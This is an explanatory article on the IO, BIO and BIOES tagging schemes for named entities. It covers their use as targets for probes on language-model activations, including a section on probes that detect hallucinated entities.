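# BIO, IO and BIOES tagging schemes as targets for probing language model activations

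## Tagging schemes and probes

Named-entity recognition is the task of finding the names in a text, such as those of people, places and organisations, and recording where each one starts and ends. Annotators mark each mention as a span, which is a run of consecutive tokens. A token is a word, a punctuation mark or, in most language models, a piece of a word. Most software for the task gives each token a single label, and a tagging scheme is the convention for turning spans into these labels. The common schemes, IO, BIO and BIOES, are named after the letters they use.

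Researchers also use these labels to study what information language models encode. They freeze a trained model, collect the vector of numbers it computes at each token (the token's activation), and train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from that vector. A probe that does well on fresh text is evidence that the activations carry information about the label. An IO probe has to detect whether a token belongs to a name, a BIO probe also has to detect whether a name starts there, and a BIOES probe has to detect where the name ends as well. No published study seems to compare the schemes using the same model, data and probe, so claims about how they differ rest partly on their definitions.

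### From spans to tags

*Recent Advances in Named Entity Recognition* (Keraghel, Morbieu and Nadif, 2024) defines the output of the task as a set of triples $(I_s, I_e, \ell)$, where $I_s$ and $I_e$ are the indices of a mention's first and last tokens and $\ell$ is its category. One label per token can replace these triples only if no token belongs to two spans. The *Introduction to the CoNLL-2000 Shared Task*, which describes a competition on dividing sentences into phrases, states that the phrases do not overlap, so a word belongs to at most one.

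One name can contain another, as "New York Film Festival" contains the place name "New York". Labeling both names would require two labels on "York", because it ends the inner name and sits in the middle of the outer one. Keraghel and colleagues point to multi-level tagging methods for such nested entities. The ordinary schemes assume flat annotation, which labels only one of the two names (here, the outer one).

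In *Text Chunking using Transformation-Based Learning*, Ramshaw and Marcus (1995) used tags instead of brackets to find "baseNPs", noun phrases with no other noun phrase inside them, in Wall Street Journal text. Their program learned local correction rules, which change one word's tag based on its neighbours. A rule that inserts or deletes a bracket can easily leave an opening bracket without a closing one. Tags avoid this problem because any tag sequence can be read as a valid structure, for instance by treating a B straight after an O as an I.

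They tagged a word I if it was inside a baseNP, O if it was outside, and B only if it was the first word of a baseNP that directly followed another. *Representing Text Chunks* (Tjong Kim Sang and Veenstra, 1999) illustrates the rule with "in Hong Kong Monday", which is tagged O I I B because "Monday" is a separate baseNP directly after "Hong Kong".

Tjong Kim Sang and Veenstra named this original scheme IOB1. They used IOB2 for a version where every phrase starts with B, whether or not it touches another, and credited the idea to Ratnaparkhi (1998). Ramshaw and Marcus had done something similar in a second experiment in the same 1995 paper, where they divided the whole sentence into noun-type and verb-type chunks and put a special tag on the first word of each. Most people now use BIO to mean IOB2. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe BIO as the standard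 approach to finding spans and cite Ramshaw and Marcus for it. The citation is slightly imprecise, since the 1995 tags for noun phrases were IOB1.

Changing from IOB1 to BIO makes a name's tags independent of what comes before it. Lester (2020) gives the example of "Real Madrid" in *iobes*, a paper on a software library for handling these tags. IOB1 normally tags the name I-ORG I-ORG, but the first tag becomes B-ORG if another organisation comes directly before it. BIO always tags it B-ORG I-ORG.

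BIOES adds two letters to BIO, E for the last token of a longer span and S for a span of only one token. The scheme is also called IOBES. Ratinov and Roth (2009) used it for their tagger in *Design Challenges and Misconceptions in Named Entity Recognition* under the name BILOU, which stands for Beginning, Inside, Last, Outside and Unit-length. Lester traces the format to Borthwick (1999), whose version was BMEWO, with M for the middle of a span and W in place of S.

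The sentence below has four spans: "Maria", "Anna", "Marco Polo" and "New York Film Festival". For simplicity, each word and punctuation mark is one token.

| Token | IO | IOB1 | BIO | BIOES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | I | I | B | S |
| gave | O | O | O | O |
| Anna | I | I | B | S |
| Marco | I | B | B | B |
| Polo | I | I | I | E |
| 's | O | O | O | O |
| diary | O | O | O | O |
| at | O | O | O | O |
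| the | O | O | O | O |
| New | I | I | B | B |
| York | I | I | I | I |
| Film | I | I | I | I |
| Festival | I | I | I | E |
| . | O | O | O | O |

These tags are untyped, meaning that they mark only position. In practice, every tag except O usually also carries the entity type, so "Maria" is B-PER in BIO. With $n$ types, IO has $n+1$ tags, BIO has $2n+1$ and BIOES has $4n+1$. The CoNLL-2003 benchmark has four types (persons, organisations, locations and a miscellaneous class), which gives 5, 9 and 17 tags respectively. Collobert, Weston and colleagues (2011), who trained neural taggers on BIOES, list 17 for that benchmark in *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch*. Ratinov and Roth give 21 for BILOU with four types, which would take five position letters per type instead of four.

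### Three binary targets, and conversion between schemes

A BIOES tag records whether a token is part of a span, whether it is the first token of one, and whether it is the last. Each of these yes-or-no facts can serve as a separate label, giving a membership target, an onset target and an end target. The token in a one-token span such as "Maria" is positive for all three.

| BIOES tag | BIO tag | IO tag | Membership | Onset | End |
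|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | O | O | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | B | I | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| I | I | I | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| E | I | I | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| S | B | I | 1 | 1 | 1 |

BIO marks whether a token is in a span and whether it starts one, but not whether it ends one. IO marks only whether a token is in a span. A probe can also be trained to distinguish B from I using only the tokens inside spans. In the running sentence, this within-span onset target has four positives and four negatives, and excludes the six O tokens.

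Rewriting S as B and E as I converts BIOES to BIO, and rewriting B as I converts BIO to IO. Both conversions discard information, and each tag can be converted without looking at its neighbors.

The way back is harder. To recover BIOES from BIO one has to look at the next token's tag: a B turns into S unless an I follows it, and an I turns into E unless another I follows it. "Anna" and "Marco" both have a B in BIO. "Anna" becomes S because the tag after it is B, and "Marco" stays B because the tag after it is I. From IO to BIO, no amount of looking at neighbouring tags is enough where spans touch. The three I tags on "Anna Marco Polo" fit one span of three tokens, three spans of one, or a split after either of the first two tokens, so adjacent entities merge. (Typed tags soften this a little, since I-PER next to I-ORG can only be two names.)

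Over a whole sentence, BIO and BIOES record exactly the same spans, but a single BIOES tag holds more information than a single BIO tag because it also shows whether the span ends at that token. This distinction resolves an apparent disagreement between Lester, who calls the various encodings equally expressive, and Collobert and colleagues, who chose IOBES (another name for BIOES) as the most expressive. Lester is right about that pair over whole sentences, but the content of each tag matters for probing because probes work on single tokens.

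Lester describes a dataset in which a faulty conversion between tagging schemes had turned I-MISC B-MISC I-MISC, the IOB1 tags for a one-token entity followed by a two-token one, into three one-token entities. "Anna Marco Polo" has the same pattern, so the same error would tag it S S S instead of S B E. The researchers who had used the data judged such mistakes too rare to change their overall results.

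A worse hazard for a probing study is not noticing that the data is in IOB1, the older IOB format. Lester notes that widely used datasets such as CoNLL-2003 come in this format. A probe trained on such files for "B against everything else" learns to detect only names that directly follow another name of the same type. In the running sentence, it would have one positive token, "Marco", while the onset target has four.

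Training separately on membership, onset and end is nearly as old as the tagging schemes themselves. Tjong Kim Sang and Veenstra compared four complete formats with three partial ones, which marked membership (plain IO), onset (an opening bracket on every first word) and end (a closing bracket on every last word). They trained a classifier for each partial format and combined the outputs in pairs, so that opening brackets plus IO produced IOB2 tags. Tjong Kim Sang later described the bracket format in *Memory-Based Shallow Parsing* as a tagging representation with two streams of brackets.

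Their experiments give an early hint that different targets depend on different surrounding words. The learner compared each word with stored training words and copied the label of the nearest match, and they tried different windows of context around the word. In the first round, on about 50,000 words, the best opening-bracket classifier to pair with IO used two words to the left and none to the right, while the best closing-bracket classifier used none to the left and two to the right. This is weak evidence, because when the learner used the three nearest matches instead of one, the best windows grew to between two and four words on each side and most of the asymmetry disappeared.

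### The linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, presented the linear probe as a general tool, though they worked on image classifiers. A language model, like theirs, is a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new activation vector for every token from the vectors of the layer below. Write $h_i^{(\ell)}$ for the activation at token $i$ after layer $\ell$. The probe computes

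$$\hat{p}_i = \operatorname{softmax}\left(W h_i^{(\ell)} + b\right).$$

$W$ has a row of weights and $b$ has a number for each tag, so $Wh+b$ contains one score per tag, or three scores for untyped BIO. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the probe predicts the tag with the highest probability. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$.

Because the scores are linear, the choice between any two tags comes down to one direction in the activation space. The probe prefers B to I wherever

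$$(w_B - w_I)\cdot h_i^{(\ell)} + (b_B - b_I) > 0,$$

with $w_B$ and $w_I$ the rows of $W$ for the two tags. A three-way BIO probe therefore has a within-span onset classifier inside it, although the O tokens also had a say in where training put the weights.

Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers because probes can be placed at many points in a model without altering it. Training a probe is also a convex problem, with no false optima to get stuck in, so a difference between two layers should not come from a lucky or unlucky training run. But low probe error does not show that the model learned what the probe detects. In a small, untrained digit-recognition network, Alain and Bengio found that random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

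*FBS* (2026) applies the method to span labels in a protocol that compares systems by how well a probe recovers chunk boundaries. It keeps each system frozen, reads the same fixed layer in all of them, and fits the softmax probe above for three passes over the data. Because O is far more frequent than the other tags, a probe could score well by predicting O most of the time. To counter this, the default weights are inversely proportional to each tag's frequency when class weighting is on.

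The protocol recommends a linear probe but also allows one with a hidden layer, and researchers disagree about which is better. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) summarises both positions and settles on a single hidden layer of 50 units as a compromise. Supporters of linear probes argue that they are less prone to memorising the training labels. Critics answer that linear probes miss some linguistic features that may be present but not linearly separable. A low onset score from a linear probe therefore does not prove that the activations lack onset information, because the information may be in a form that $Wh+b$ cannot pick out.

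A linear probe is a form of logistic regression, which, as Jurafsky and Martin stress, assigns a class to a single observation and is not a sequence model. Many taggers *are* sequence models. A conditional random field, the classic example, scores a complete sequence of tags, and Collobert and colleagues did the same with a neural network. They gave a tag sequence $y_1,\dots,y_T$ the score

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(A_{y_{t-1},\,y_t} + f_{y_t,\,t}\right),$$

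where $f_{y_t,t}$ is the network's score for tag $y_t$ at word $t$, and $A$ holds a learned score for each step from one tag to the next. A very low score for the step from O to I, say, all but rules out an I with no B before it. On CoNLL-2003 this sentence-level training gave their basic network an F1 of 81.47, against 79.53 when it treated each word independently. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here over whole spans.)

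Using neighboring labels to predict each tag helps a tagger, but it would confound a probe's measurement. In "Marco Polo", "Polo" might be tagged I because "Marco" was tagged B, rather than because of anything in its own activation. A probe therefore labels each token separately, so its output can contain sequences that are invalid under the scheme, which complicates scoring whole spans.

### Layers and context

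A probing curve plots probe scores by layer, with a separate probe trained on each layer's activations. Alain and Bengio plotted some early examples. In the image classifier ResNet-50, probe error fell from 0.94 after the first block of layers to 0.31 after the last, with one tiny increase along the way.

Probe performance in language models does not always keep rising up to the final layer. *ToMMeR* (2025) reports a small detector of entity mentions, trained separately on each of the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B. Its performance was largely stable across layers but dropped noticeably at the last one. *ToMMeR* suggests that the model probably discards entity information there to predict the next token. Because the detector targets mentions as a whole, its results do not show separately how well each layer encodes whether a token starts a mention, belongs to one or ends one.

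Probe accuracy can rise from one layer to the next even though each layer is computed from the one before and, by the data processing inequality, cannot contain information about the input that the earlier layer lacked. Alain and Bengio explain that a probe measures how easy the information is to extract, and later layers can make it easier. In language models, accuracy can also rise because the probe reads the vector at one token, which can gain information from other tokens in later layers. The inequality applies to a layer's activations taken together, not to each token's vector separately.

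Which other tokens depends on the kind of model. In a causal model, such as the Llama and GPT families, the activation at a token depends only on that token and earlier ones:

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = f_\ell(x_1,\dots,x_i).$$

In a bidirectional encoder such as BERT it depends on the entire input:

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = f_\ell(x_1,\dots,x_n).$$

Suppose the running sentence were "Maria gave Anna Marco 's diary", without "Polo". In a causal model, the activation at "Marco" would be the same at every layer. Its BIO tag would still be B, but its BIOES tag would change from B to S, and no probe on that activation could tell the two cases apart. A probe could only guess from how often a token like "Marco" in that position is a complete name. In a bidirectional encoder, the activation can differ between the two sentences because it also depends on the next token.

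## Span membership: what an IO probe detects

An untyped IO probe learns the membership target. If the $k$-th span in a text runs from token $a_k$ to token $b_k$, the target at token $i$ is

$$m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_k \le i \le b_k \text{ for some } k,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the running sentence, the IO target is 1 at eight of the 14 tokens. Four of those eight are in "New York Film Festival", which is only one of the four names. Because the target is defined per token, a long name has more influence than a short one on both the probe's training and its score.

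### Word identity, capitals and context

A probe could often label a word correctly from a vector that encoded only the word's identity, since a word like "Marco" is nearly always part of a name and "gave" almost never is. Capital letters also help, at least in English, though they are less reliable at the start of a sentence. They help much less in German, which capitalises every noun.

The word "of" is a harder case. It is inside the span in "Bank of England" but has the tag O in "Results of Belgian first", a line from the CoNLL-2003 training data. It is lowercase in both phrases, so a probe can tell the two uses apart only if the activation at "of" carries information about the surrounding words.

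The preceding word is usually a good clue to whether a token is inside a span. But "of" is part of the name in "The Bank of England refused" and outside it in "The Bank of course refused", where it belongs to "of course". A probe on a causal model must give "of" the same label in both sentences, because they differ only after it. Membership can therefore depend on later words, as the end of a span does, though probably less often, since most text that begins "The Bank of" goes on to complete a name.

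Whether a determiner counts as part of a span depends on the annotation rules. CoNLL-2003 leaves "the" out of "the British Broadcasting Corporation". The ARRAU corpus, which marks noun phrases in general, not only names, includes the determiner, so both tokens of "The gene" are inside a span. A probe trained on one corpus would make systematic errors on the other because of the different annotation rules, not because of anything in the language model.

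Loáiciga, Beyer and Schlangen (2022), in *New or Old?*, used ARRAU to probe Transformer-XL, a causal model that can draw on long stretches of earlier text. They prepared two versions of the data, one with whole noun phrases and one with only the head of each phrase (the main noun, a name or a pronoun). To give some idea of how much context matters, they also ran the same probes on static fastText vectors, which are the same for a word wherever it occurs. The scores below are for finding the phrases or heads without classifying them, using a linear layer followed by a conditional random field.

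| Vectors | F1, heads only | F1, whole phrases |
|---|---|---|
| fastText (static) | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Transformer-XL | 0.81 | 0.60 |

The contextual vectors add 0.06 for heads and 0.21 for whole phrases. Loáiciga and colleagues suggest that finding heads is close to finding nouns, which would explain why static vectors do so well on heads. Whole phrases contain many words like "of" and "the", whose identity does little to show whether they belong to a phrase.

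These numbers measure membership only indirectly. The labels were BIO tags and the F1 is computed over whole spans, so one wrong token makes the whole phrase count as wrong. For example, one probe tagged "an environmental cleanup" as O O B, finding the head but missing the two words before it. That would get one token out of three right on a membership target, but it gets no credit on a span score. The scores also come from single runs, and the random field can use neighbouring tags. When Loáiciga and colleagues added an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the sentence token by token, the advantage of Transformer-XL on whole phrases shrank from 0.21 to 0.07. An LSTM can build context itself, so a probe that contains one is a poor way to measure how much context the activations already hold.

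### Untyped and typed membership

The probabilities of a typed IO probe still contain a membership estimate, because

$$P(\text{inside}) = \sum_{c} P(\text{I-}c) = 1 - P(\text{O}),$$

where $c$ runs over the types. If the probe labels "New" in "New York Film Festival" as a location, it has the membership right and the type wrong. A single accuracy figure for typed tags mixes these two kinds of error.

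All four tokens of that name carry the type EVENT, including "New". But "at the New" could also continue as "New York Stock Exchange", an organisation, or "New Forest", a location. In a causal model, a typed probe at "New" cannot reliably distinguish these types, while the untyped target is 1 in all three cases. A typed probe can therefore look weak on the first words of names even where the model separates names from ordinary text very well. The last word often determines the type, so the last token is a better place to read it.

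Loáiciga and colleagues measured how much adding a different kind of type lowers F1. Their main experiment used the tags B-new and I-new for mentions of something new to the text, B-old and I-old for mentions of something already introduced, and O for tokens outside any mention. With the linear layer and random field, average F1 was 0.71 on heads and 0.51 on whole phrases, each about 0.1 below the untyped score. This experiment does not test the "New York" problem, where the type depends on words still to come, because whether a mention is new depends on earlier text.

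Results from Loáiciga and colleagues suggest that finding a mention can be harder than classifying it. When they gave a simple classifier the summed vectors of a complete mention, it sorted new from old with 85% accuracy on whole phrases and 87% on heads. When the probe also had to find the mentions, a simple rule based on parts of speech scored 0.67 on whole phrases, slightly better than their strongest probe at 0.66. They used only the model's last layer, so we don't know whether an earlier layer would have done better.

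### How often IO merges names

To turn IO tags back into spans, one treats every unbroken run of I tokens as a single name. In the running sentence this gives "Maria", "Anna Marco Polo" and "New York Film Festival". Two of the three recovered spans are correct, and they account for two of the four real ones:

$$P = \tfrac{2}{3}, \qquad R = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \tfrac{4}{7} \approx 0.57.$$

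Even an IO probe that labels all 14 tokens correctly gets this score. Adding entity types would not help, since Anna and Marco Polo are both persons.

Adjacent entities of the same type occur in real data. Lignos and Kamyab (2020), in *If You Build Your Own NER Scorer, Non-replicable Results Will Come*, quote the phrase "Australian Davis Cup captain John Newcombe" from CoNLL-2003. The annotators marked "Australian" and "Davis Cup" as two separate miscellaneous entities, so IO merges them.

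If no two names of the same type are adjacent, IO tags recover every boundary exactly. The scheme loses boundaries only where such names are adjacent, so *A Survey on Semantic Processing Techniques* (2023) goes too far when it states that IO fails to specify where entities are.

The original CoNLL-2003 files use IOB1, which puts a B tag only on an entity that directly follows another of the same type, so one could count these cases by counting the B tags. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task* (Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, 2003) reports 23,499 entities in the English training set but not how many of them have a B. The count has to use the original files or a faithful copy. The version described on Hugging Face uses IOB2, which starts every entity with a B, so there one would have to count only the B tags that directly follow a B or I of the same type.

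*Biomedical NER for the Enterprise with Distillated BERN2 and the Kazu Framework* (Yoon, Jackson and colleagues, 2022) reports that, of 102,569 entities in 106,921 sentences from biomedical articles, 466 (0.45%) had a neighbour that IO could not separate from them. In "goldfish Carassius auratus", for example, the common name and the Latin name are separate entities of the same type. Yoon and colleagues had expected few such cases because scientific writers tend to put a comma or a word such as "and" between names, and the tokenizers of modern language models keep these as separate tokens.

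The effect on span scores is easy to bound. Suppose a corpus has $N$ entities and $t$ places where two of the same type touch. Perfect IO tags yield $N-t$ spans. Each touching place spoils at most two real entities, so at least $N-2t$ of those spans are correct, and

$$F_1 \ge \frac{2(N-2t)}{2N-t}.$$

The running sentence has $N=4$ and $t=1$, which gives 4/7 again. With 102,569 entities and at most 466 touching places, the bound is 0.993. In text like this, merging would lower an otherwise perfect probe's F1 by less than one point.

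That figure may be unreliable. Yoon and colleagues also state that 97.3% of the entities have no adjacent neighbour of the same class, which would leave 2,755 exceptions instead of 466, and they do not explain the difference. Using 2,755 lowers the bound to 0.96. An existing tagger, BERN2, also predicted the entities, and if BERN2 sometimes merges touching names, such names would look rarer than they are. Yoon and colleagues list the lack of figures from manually labelled data as a limitation. They advise against IO for commercial use, where the input may lack the complete punctuation of scientific writing. Headlines, tables and chat messages seem likely to have more touching names, though the biomedical figures cannot show how many more.

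### Probes for fabricated entities

Recent work on hallucination, the tendency of language models to state invented facts, uses labels that resemble typed membership. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model writes. They collected long answers to factual questions and had another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, mark the entities and check them by web search. Every token of an entity that the search did not support is labeled 1, and all other tokens, including those in supported entities, are labeled 0.

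In IO terms, the target is a single type, "fabricated", and real entities count as O. "Marco Polo" would be positive in a false citation and negative in a correct one, so the probe has to detect more than whether a token belongs to an entity.

The linear probe reads one layer, about 95% of the way up the model. On a set of long answers, it reached an AUC of 0.85 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.87 for Llama-3.3-70B. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen fabricated entity scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best method based on the model's own uncertainty reached 0.76 and 0.71, respectively. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of real entities, the linear probe detected 59% of the fabricated ones for the smaller model and 65% for the larger.

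Those scores show that the activations help to separate fabricated entities from real ones, but they don't measure how well the probe separates entities from ordinary text, because Obeso and colleagues scored only the spans already marked in the annotation. Each span's score was the highest score of any token in it. A probe that also fired on many ordinary words between the entities would have had the same AUC.

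The labels are also noisy. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 sampled entities. In a separate test on passages with planted errors, the annotation process caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

Labelling every token also caused a problem in training. In the span "born in 2002", perhaps only the last digits are wrong, yet "born" and "in" have the same label as the year. Llama's activation at "born" cannot depend on the year that follows. Obeso and colleagues dealt with this by combining two losses:

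$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\omega)\sum_{i} w_i\,\mathrm{BCE}(y_i, p_i) \;+\; \omega \sum_{s} \mathrm{BCE}\!\left(y_s, \max_{i\in s} p_i\right).$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no labels. $y$ is the label of a token or span, and $p_i$ is the probe's output at token $i$. The first sum applies the loss to every token separately, with weight $w_i = 10$ inside entities and 1 elsewhere. The second uses only the highest output in each span $s$, so its loss is low for a fabricated span if at least one token scores high, and for a real span only if every token scores low.

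As $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, the probe shifts from learning a membership-style label to learning to react somewhere within each fabricated span. A low score at "born" therefore doesn't show that the probe failed to detect that the word was part of the span, so its token scores should not be read as an IO tagging. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) also trains token-level probes on labelled answers to this family of prompts, comparing linear probes with small neural networks on a frozen Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

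### When membership is the right target

IO labels work well for flagging doubtful words, because a reader who sees two invented names highlighted as one block still knows which words to check. Span membership is also the natural target for finding the layer at which a model's activations begin to distinguish entities from ordinary text. Untyped labels are safer for this purpose, because they don't require the probe to predict a name's type before the model has read the words that determine it.

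It is the wrong target for questions about how many entities a text contains or where one gives way to the next.

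## Entity onset: what the B tag adds

To count names, a probe has to detect onset, which BIO marks with B. A token gets a B if it is inside a span and the token before it is not inside the same span. Write $m_i$ for the membership target, and let $c_i$ be 1 when tokens $i-1$ and $i$ belong to the same span and 0 otherwise (so $c_1 = 0$). The onset target is then

$$o_i = m_i\,(1 - c_i).$$

In the running sentence, "Marco" is inside a span and has onset label 1 because it starts a new name, separate from "Anna" just before it. "York" in "New York Film Festival" is also inside a span, but its label is 0 because the span starts at "New". In "They visited York Minster", "York" starts the name, so its label is 1.

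Membership alone does not always determine onset. Marking every inside token that follows an outside one, $m_i(1-m_{i-1})$, gives the right label for "York" in both phrases but the wrong one for "Marco", because IO does not mark the boundary between adjacent names. A probe also has no access to the previous token's membership, so it can label "York" correctly in both phrases only if the vector at "York" contains some information about the word before.

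### B against everything, and B against I

A researcher can train an onset probe to separate B tokens from all other tokens or only from I tokens (the within-span target). The two probes can score very differently on the same activations.

Imagine a detector that has learned membership perfectly and knows nothing about boundaries, so it gives every inside token the same high score and every outside token the same low one. In the running sentence, B against everything has four positives and ten negatives, of which six are O and four are I. Each positive outranks the six O tokens and ties with the four I tokens. With ties counting half, the AUC is

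$$\frac{6 + \tfrac12\cdot 4}{10} = 0.8.$$

In general the value is $1 - q/2$, where $q$ is the share of I tokens among the negatives. Most tokens in ordinary text are O, so $q$ is small. If $q$ were 5%, the detector would reach 0.975 without any information about where names start. The same detector would get 0.5, which is chance, at separating B tokens from I tokens.

A high score on separating B from all other tags is therefore mostly evidence that the detector can tell whether a token belongs to a name. It labels "Marco" correctly only because it fires on every token of every name, so it also fires on "York" in "New York".

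A three-way BIO probe allows both measurements without any retraining. Its probability for B factors into

$$p_B = (p_B + p_I)\cdot\frac{p_B}{p_B+p_I}.$$

The probability of a B tag is the probability that the token is inside a span times the probability that a token inside a span is the first one. The usual training loss, the sum of $-\log p$ for the correct tags, splits the same way, into a membership loss over all tokens and an onset loss over the tokens inside spans. Reporting the two losses separately would show which one changes with the model or layer.

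Even a probe that separates B from I may rely on shortcuts. Word identity alone would get many tokens right, because "Maria" nearly always starts a name and "Festival" seldom does. "York" is a good test because it occurs in both positions. A probe could also check whether the previous token looks like ordinary text, which works for nearly every name because few names are adjacent. This fails on "Marco" when it directly follows "Anna" as a separate name. Adjacent names are too rare to affect an average much, so researchers testing whether a model represents the boundary itself should score them separately.

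### Which words decide the onset

The factor $c_i$ describes a pair of neighbouring tokens, and a causal model always has access to the earlier one. At "York", the model has already processed "New" or "visited", and it can copy information from that position through attention, which adds information from other tokens to each token's vector. *Embedded Named Entity Recognition using Probing Classifiers* (2024) uses this pairwise property directly in a name tagger built from probes on causal models. One classifier predicts the entity type from the activation at a single token, and another detects spans from attention weights, which the model computes for pairs of tokens.

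The factor $m_i$ is harder because membership can depend on later words, as it did for "of" after "The Bank". "Will" starts a name in "Will Smith objected" and is a verb in "Will the bank object", but a probe on a causal model cannot distinguish the two at that token. This problem is probably worse at the first token of a name than at later ones, because at "Smith" the model has already processed part of the name, while at "Will" it has processed only that word and any ordinary text before it.

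Restricting the probe to tokens inside spans removes most of this difficulty, because span membership is then given. Some remains where names are adjacent. "Marco" is tagged B in the running sentence but I in "Maria gave Anna Marco a lift", where "Anna Marco" is one person's full name. The two sentences are identical through "Marco" and differ only in what follows.

### Hiding and restoring the later words

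Several experiments have measured how much causal models lose by not seeing later words when they tag names. A causal model enforces the restriction with a mask on attention. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j + M_{ij}}{\sqrt d}\right), \qquad M_{ij} = \begin{cases}0 & j\le i\\ -\infty & j>i,\end{cases}$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors computed from the two tokens and $d$ is their length. The $-\infty$ forces the weight on every later token to zero. Replacing it with 0 removes the mask and lets each token draw on the whole sentence.

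*Label Supervised LLaMA Finetuning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) put a token classifier on the last layer of LLaMA-2-7B and fine-tuned the model with and without the causal mask. Removing the mask raised F1 from 74.8 to 93.2 on CoNLL-2003 and from 77.4 to 92.1 on OntoNotes, another dataset of annotated names. A larger model did not make up for the later words that the mask hides, since the masked 13B version scored 74.1 on CoNLL-2003. The mask made little difference for classifying whole texts. On the sentiment dataset SST2, for example, accuracy was 96.7% with it and 97.4% without. In that task, the masked classifier reads the last token, which can attend to the entire text.

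Dukić and Šnajder (2024), in *Looking Right is Sometimes Right*, divided the 32 layers of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B into four groups of eight and tried all 16 combinations of keeping or removing the mask in each group.

Kukić, Čuljak and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling*, left the mask alone and repeated the input. In the second copy of a sentence of $n$ tokens, the activation at token $i$ is

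$$h_{n+i} = f(x_1,\dots,x_n,\,x_1,\dots,x_i),$$

so it can draw on the complete first copy, including the words that follow token $i$. They fine-tuned seven causal models this way on four datasets. Repeating the input more than once gave the best score in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, and the largest gain came from the first repetition.

The table gives F1 on the CoNLL-2003 test set.

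| Experiment | Model | Mask kept | Mask removed in all layers | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B | 74.8 | 93.2 | – |
| Dukić and Šnajder | Llama2-7B | 74.4 | 90.8 | 92.0 (mask removed in the middle 16 layers) |
| Dukić and Šnajder | Mistral-7B | 75.6 | 92.7 | 92.7 (mask removed in the first 24 layers) |
| Kukić and colleagues | Mistral-7B | – | 93.7 | 93.8 (input repeated four times) |

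The mask lowers scores by 16 to 18 points in each of the first three rows. On Mistral-7B, the difference between repeating the input and removing the mask is well within the margin of error. *Improving Transfer Learning for Sequence Labeling Tasks* (Dukić, 2025) presents the layer-group experiments again, but that chapter of the thesis is adapted from the 2024 paper, so it does not count as a replication.

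We can't tell from these experiments how much of this loss comes from B tags. Dukić and Šnajder trained on IOB2 tags, which is another name for BIO, as did Kukić and colleagues, while Li and colleagues name no scheme. All of them report their main results as a single F1 with no breakdown by tag. The tags also included entity types, and a wrong type is penalized as much as a missed name, so some of the loss probably comes from names like "New York Stock Exchange", whose first word doesn't determine the type.

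Dukić and Šnajder's results on other tasks give a hint. They ran the same comparison on text chunking (dividing sentences into phrases), on finding words that signal events, and on finding the aspects of a restaurant that a review comments on. For each dataset, they also calculated the share of the labelled spans' grammatical relations that point to the right. These are the test scores for Llama2-7B.

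| Task | Relations to the right | F1, mask kept | F1, best unmasking | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 59% | 74.4 | 92.0 | 17.6 |
| Chunking | 52% | 86.4 | 88.5 | 2.1 |
| Event words | 41% | 57.4 | 61.6 | 4.2 |
| Restaurant aspects | 40% | 48.2 | 54.6 | 6.4 |

Dukić and Šnajder connect the large gain on names to the high share of relations to the right. But chunking has the second-highest share and the smallest gain, so the share explains little by itself. Nearly every word belongs to some phrase, so a chunker mostly has to separate B from I and choose the phrase type, and rarely has to separate I from O. If the B/I boundary depended heavily on later words, the mask should have hurt chunking badly. The small loss fits the idea that a model can usually place a left boundary from the text already read, and that the mask hurts names more because whether a word belongs to a name, and the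 type of name, depend on what comes next. This support is weak, since the two tasks differ in many other ways.

### From fine-tuned models to frozen probes

Fine-tuning adjusted weights inside all these models as well as training the classifier. A probe leaves the model unchanged, so its scores could differ in either direction between conditions. The masked results still suggest a limit for probes. Fine-tuning could have left the model unchanged and trained only the classifier, so a linear probe on the last layer of the same frozen model probably wouldn't score much above 75 on the same test. A researcher who saw such a score might conclude that Llama-2 represents names poorly, even though the missing words would explain much of the low score.

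The unmasked results carry over less well. A frozen causal model has never learned to use later tokens, and switching off its mask would run it under conditions absent from its training. Dukić and Šnajder also trained a causal model of 68 million parameters from scratch and found that removing the mask during fine-tuning brought no gain. The gain from unmasking therefore depends on whether the model can learn to use the later tokens, and does not directly measure how much information they hold.

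Instruction-tuned versions of the same models kept their causal masks and listed the names after processing the full sentence. Mistral-7B reached 88.7 this way, 13 points above its masked token classifier, although Llama2-7B gained only about 3. These results show that a causal model can hold information about a name that is absent at the name's own position, so a probe at the name's first token would miss anything the model computes later.

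One way around this for probing could be to feed a frozen model the sentence twice and train the onset probe on the second copy, where the activations at "Will" can reflect the whole sentence. Comparing probe results on the two copies would estimate how much the lack of later words limits the probe. Kukić and colleagues argue that models need fine-tuning to make full use of the repetitions, so a frozen model might show a smaller difference than theirs.

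### Where B goes when a word is split

So far each word has been one token. Tokenizers split rarer words, including many names, into pieces. *DeformAr* (2025), a framework for analysing name taggers, gives the example of "Nadim", which its tokenizer splits into "Na", "##di" and "##m" (the hashes mark a piece that continues a word). The annotation has one B for the whole word, so a researcher has to decide which pieces receive it.

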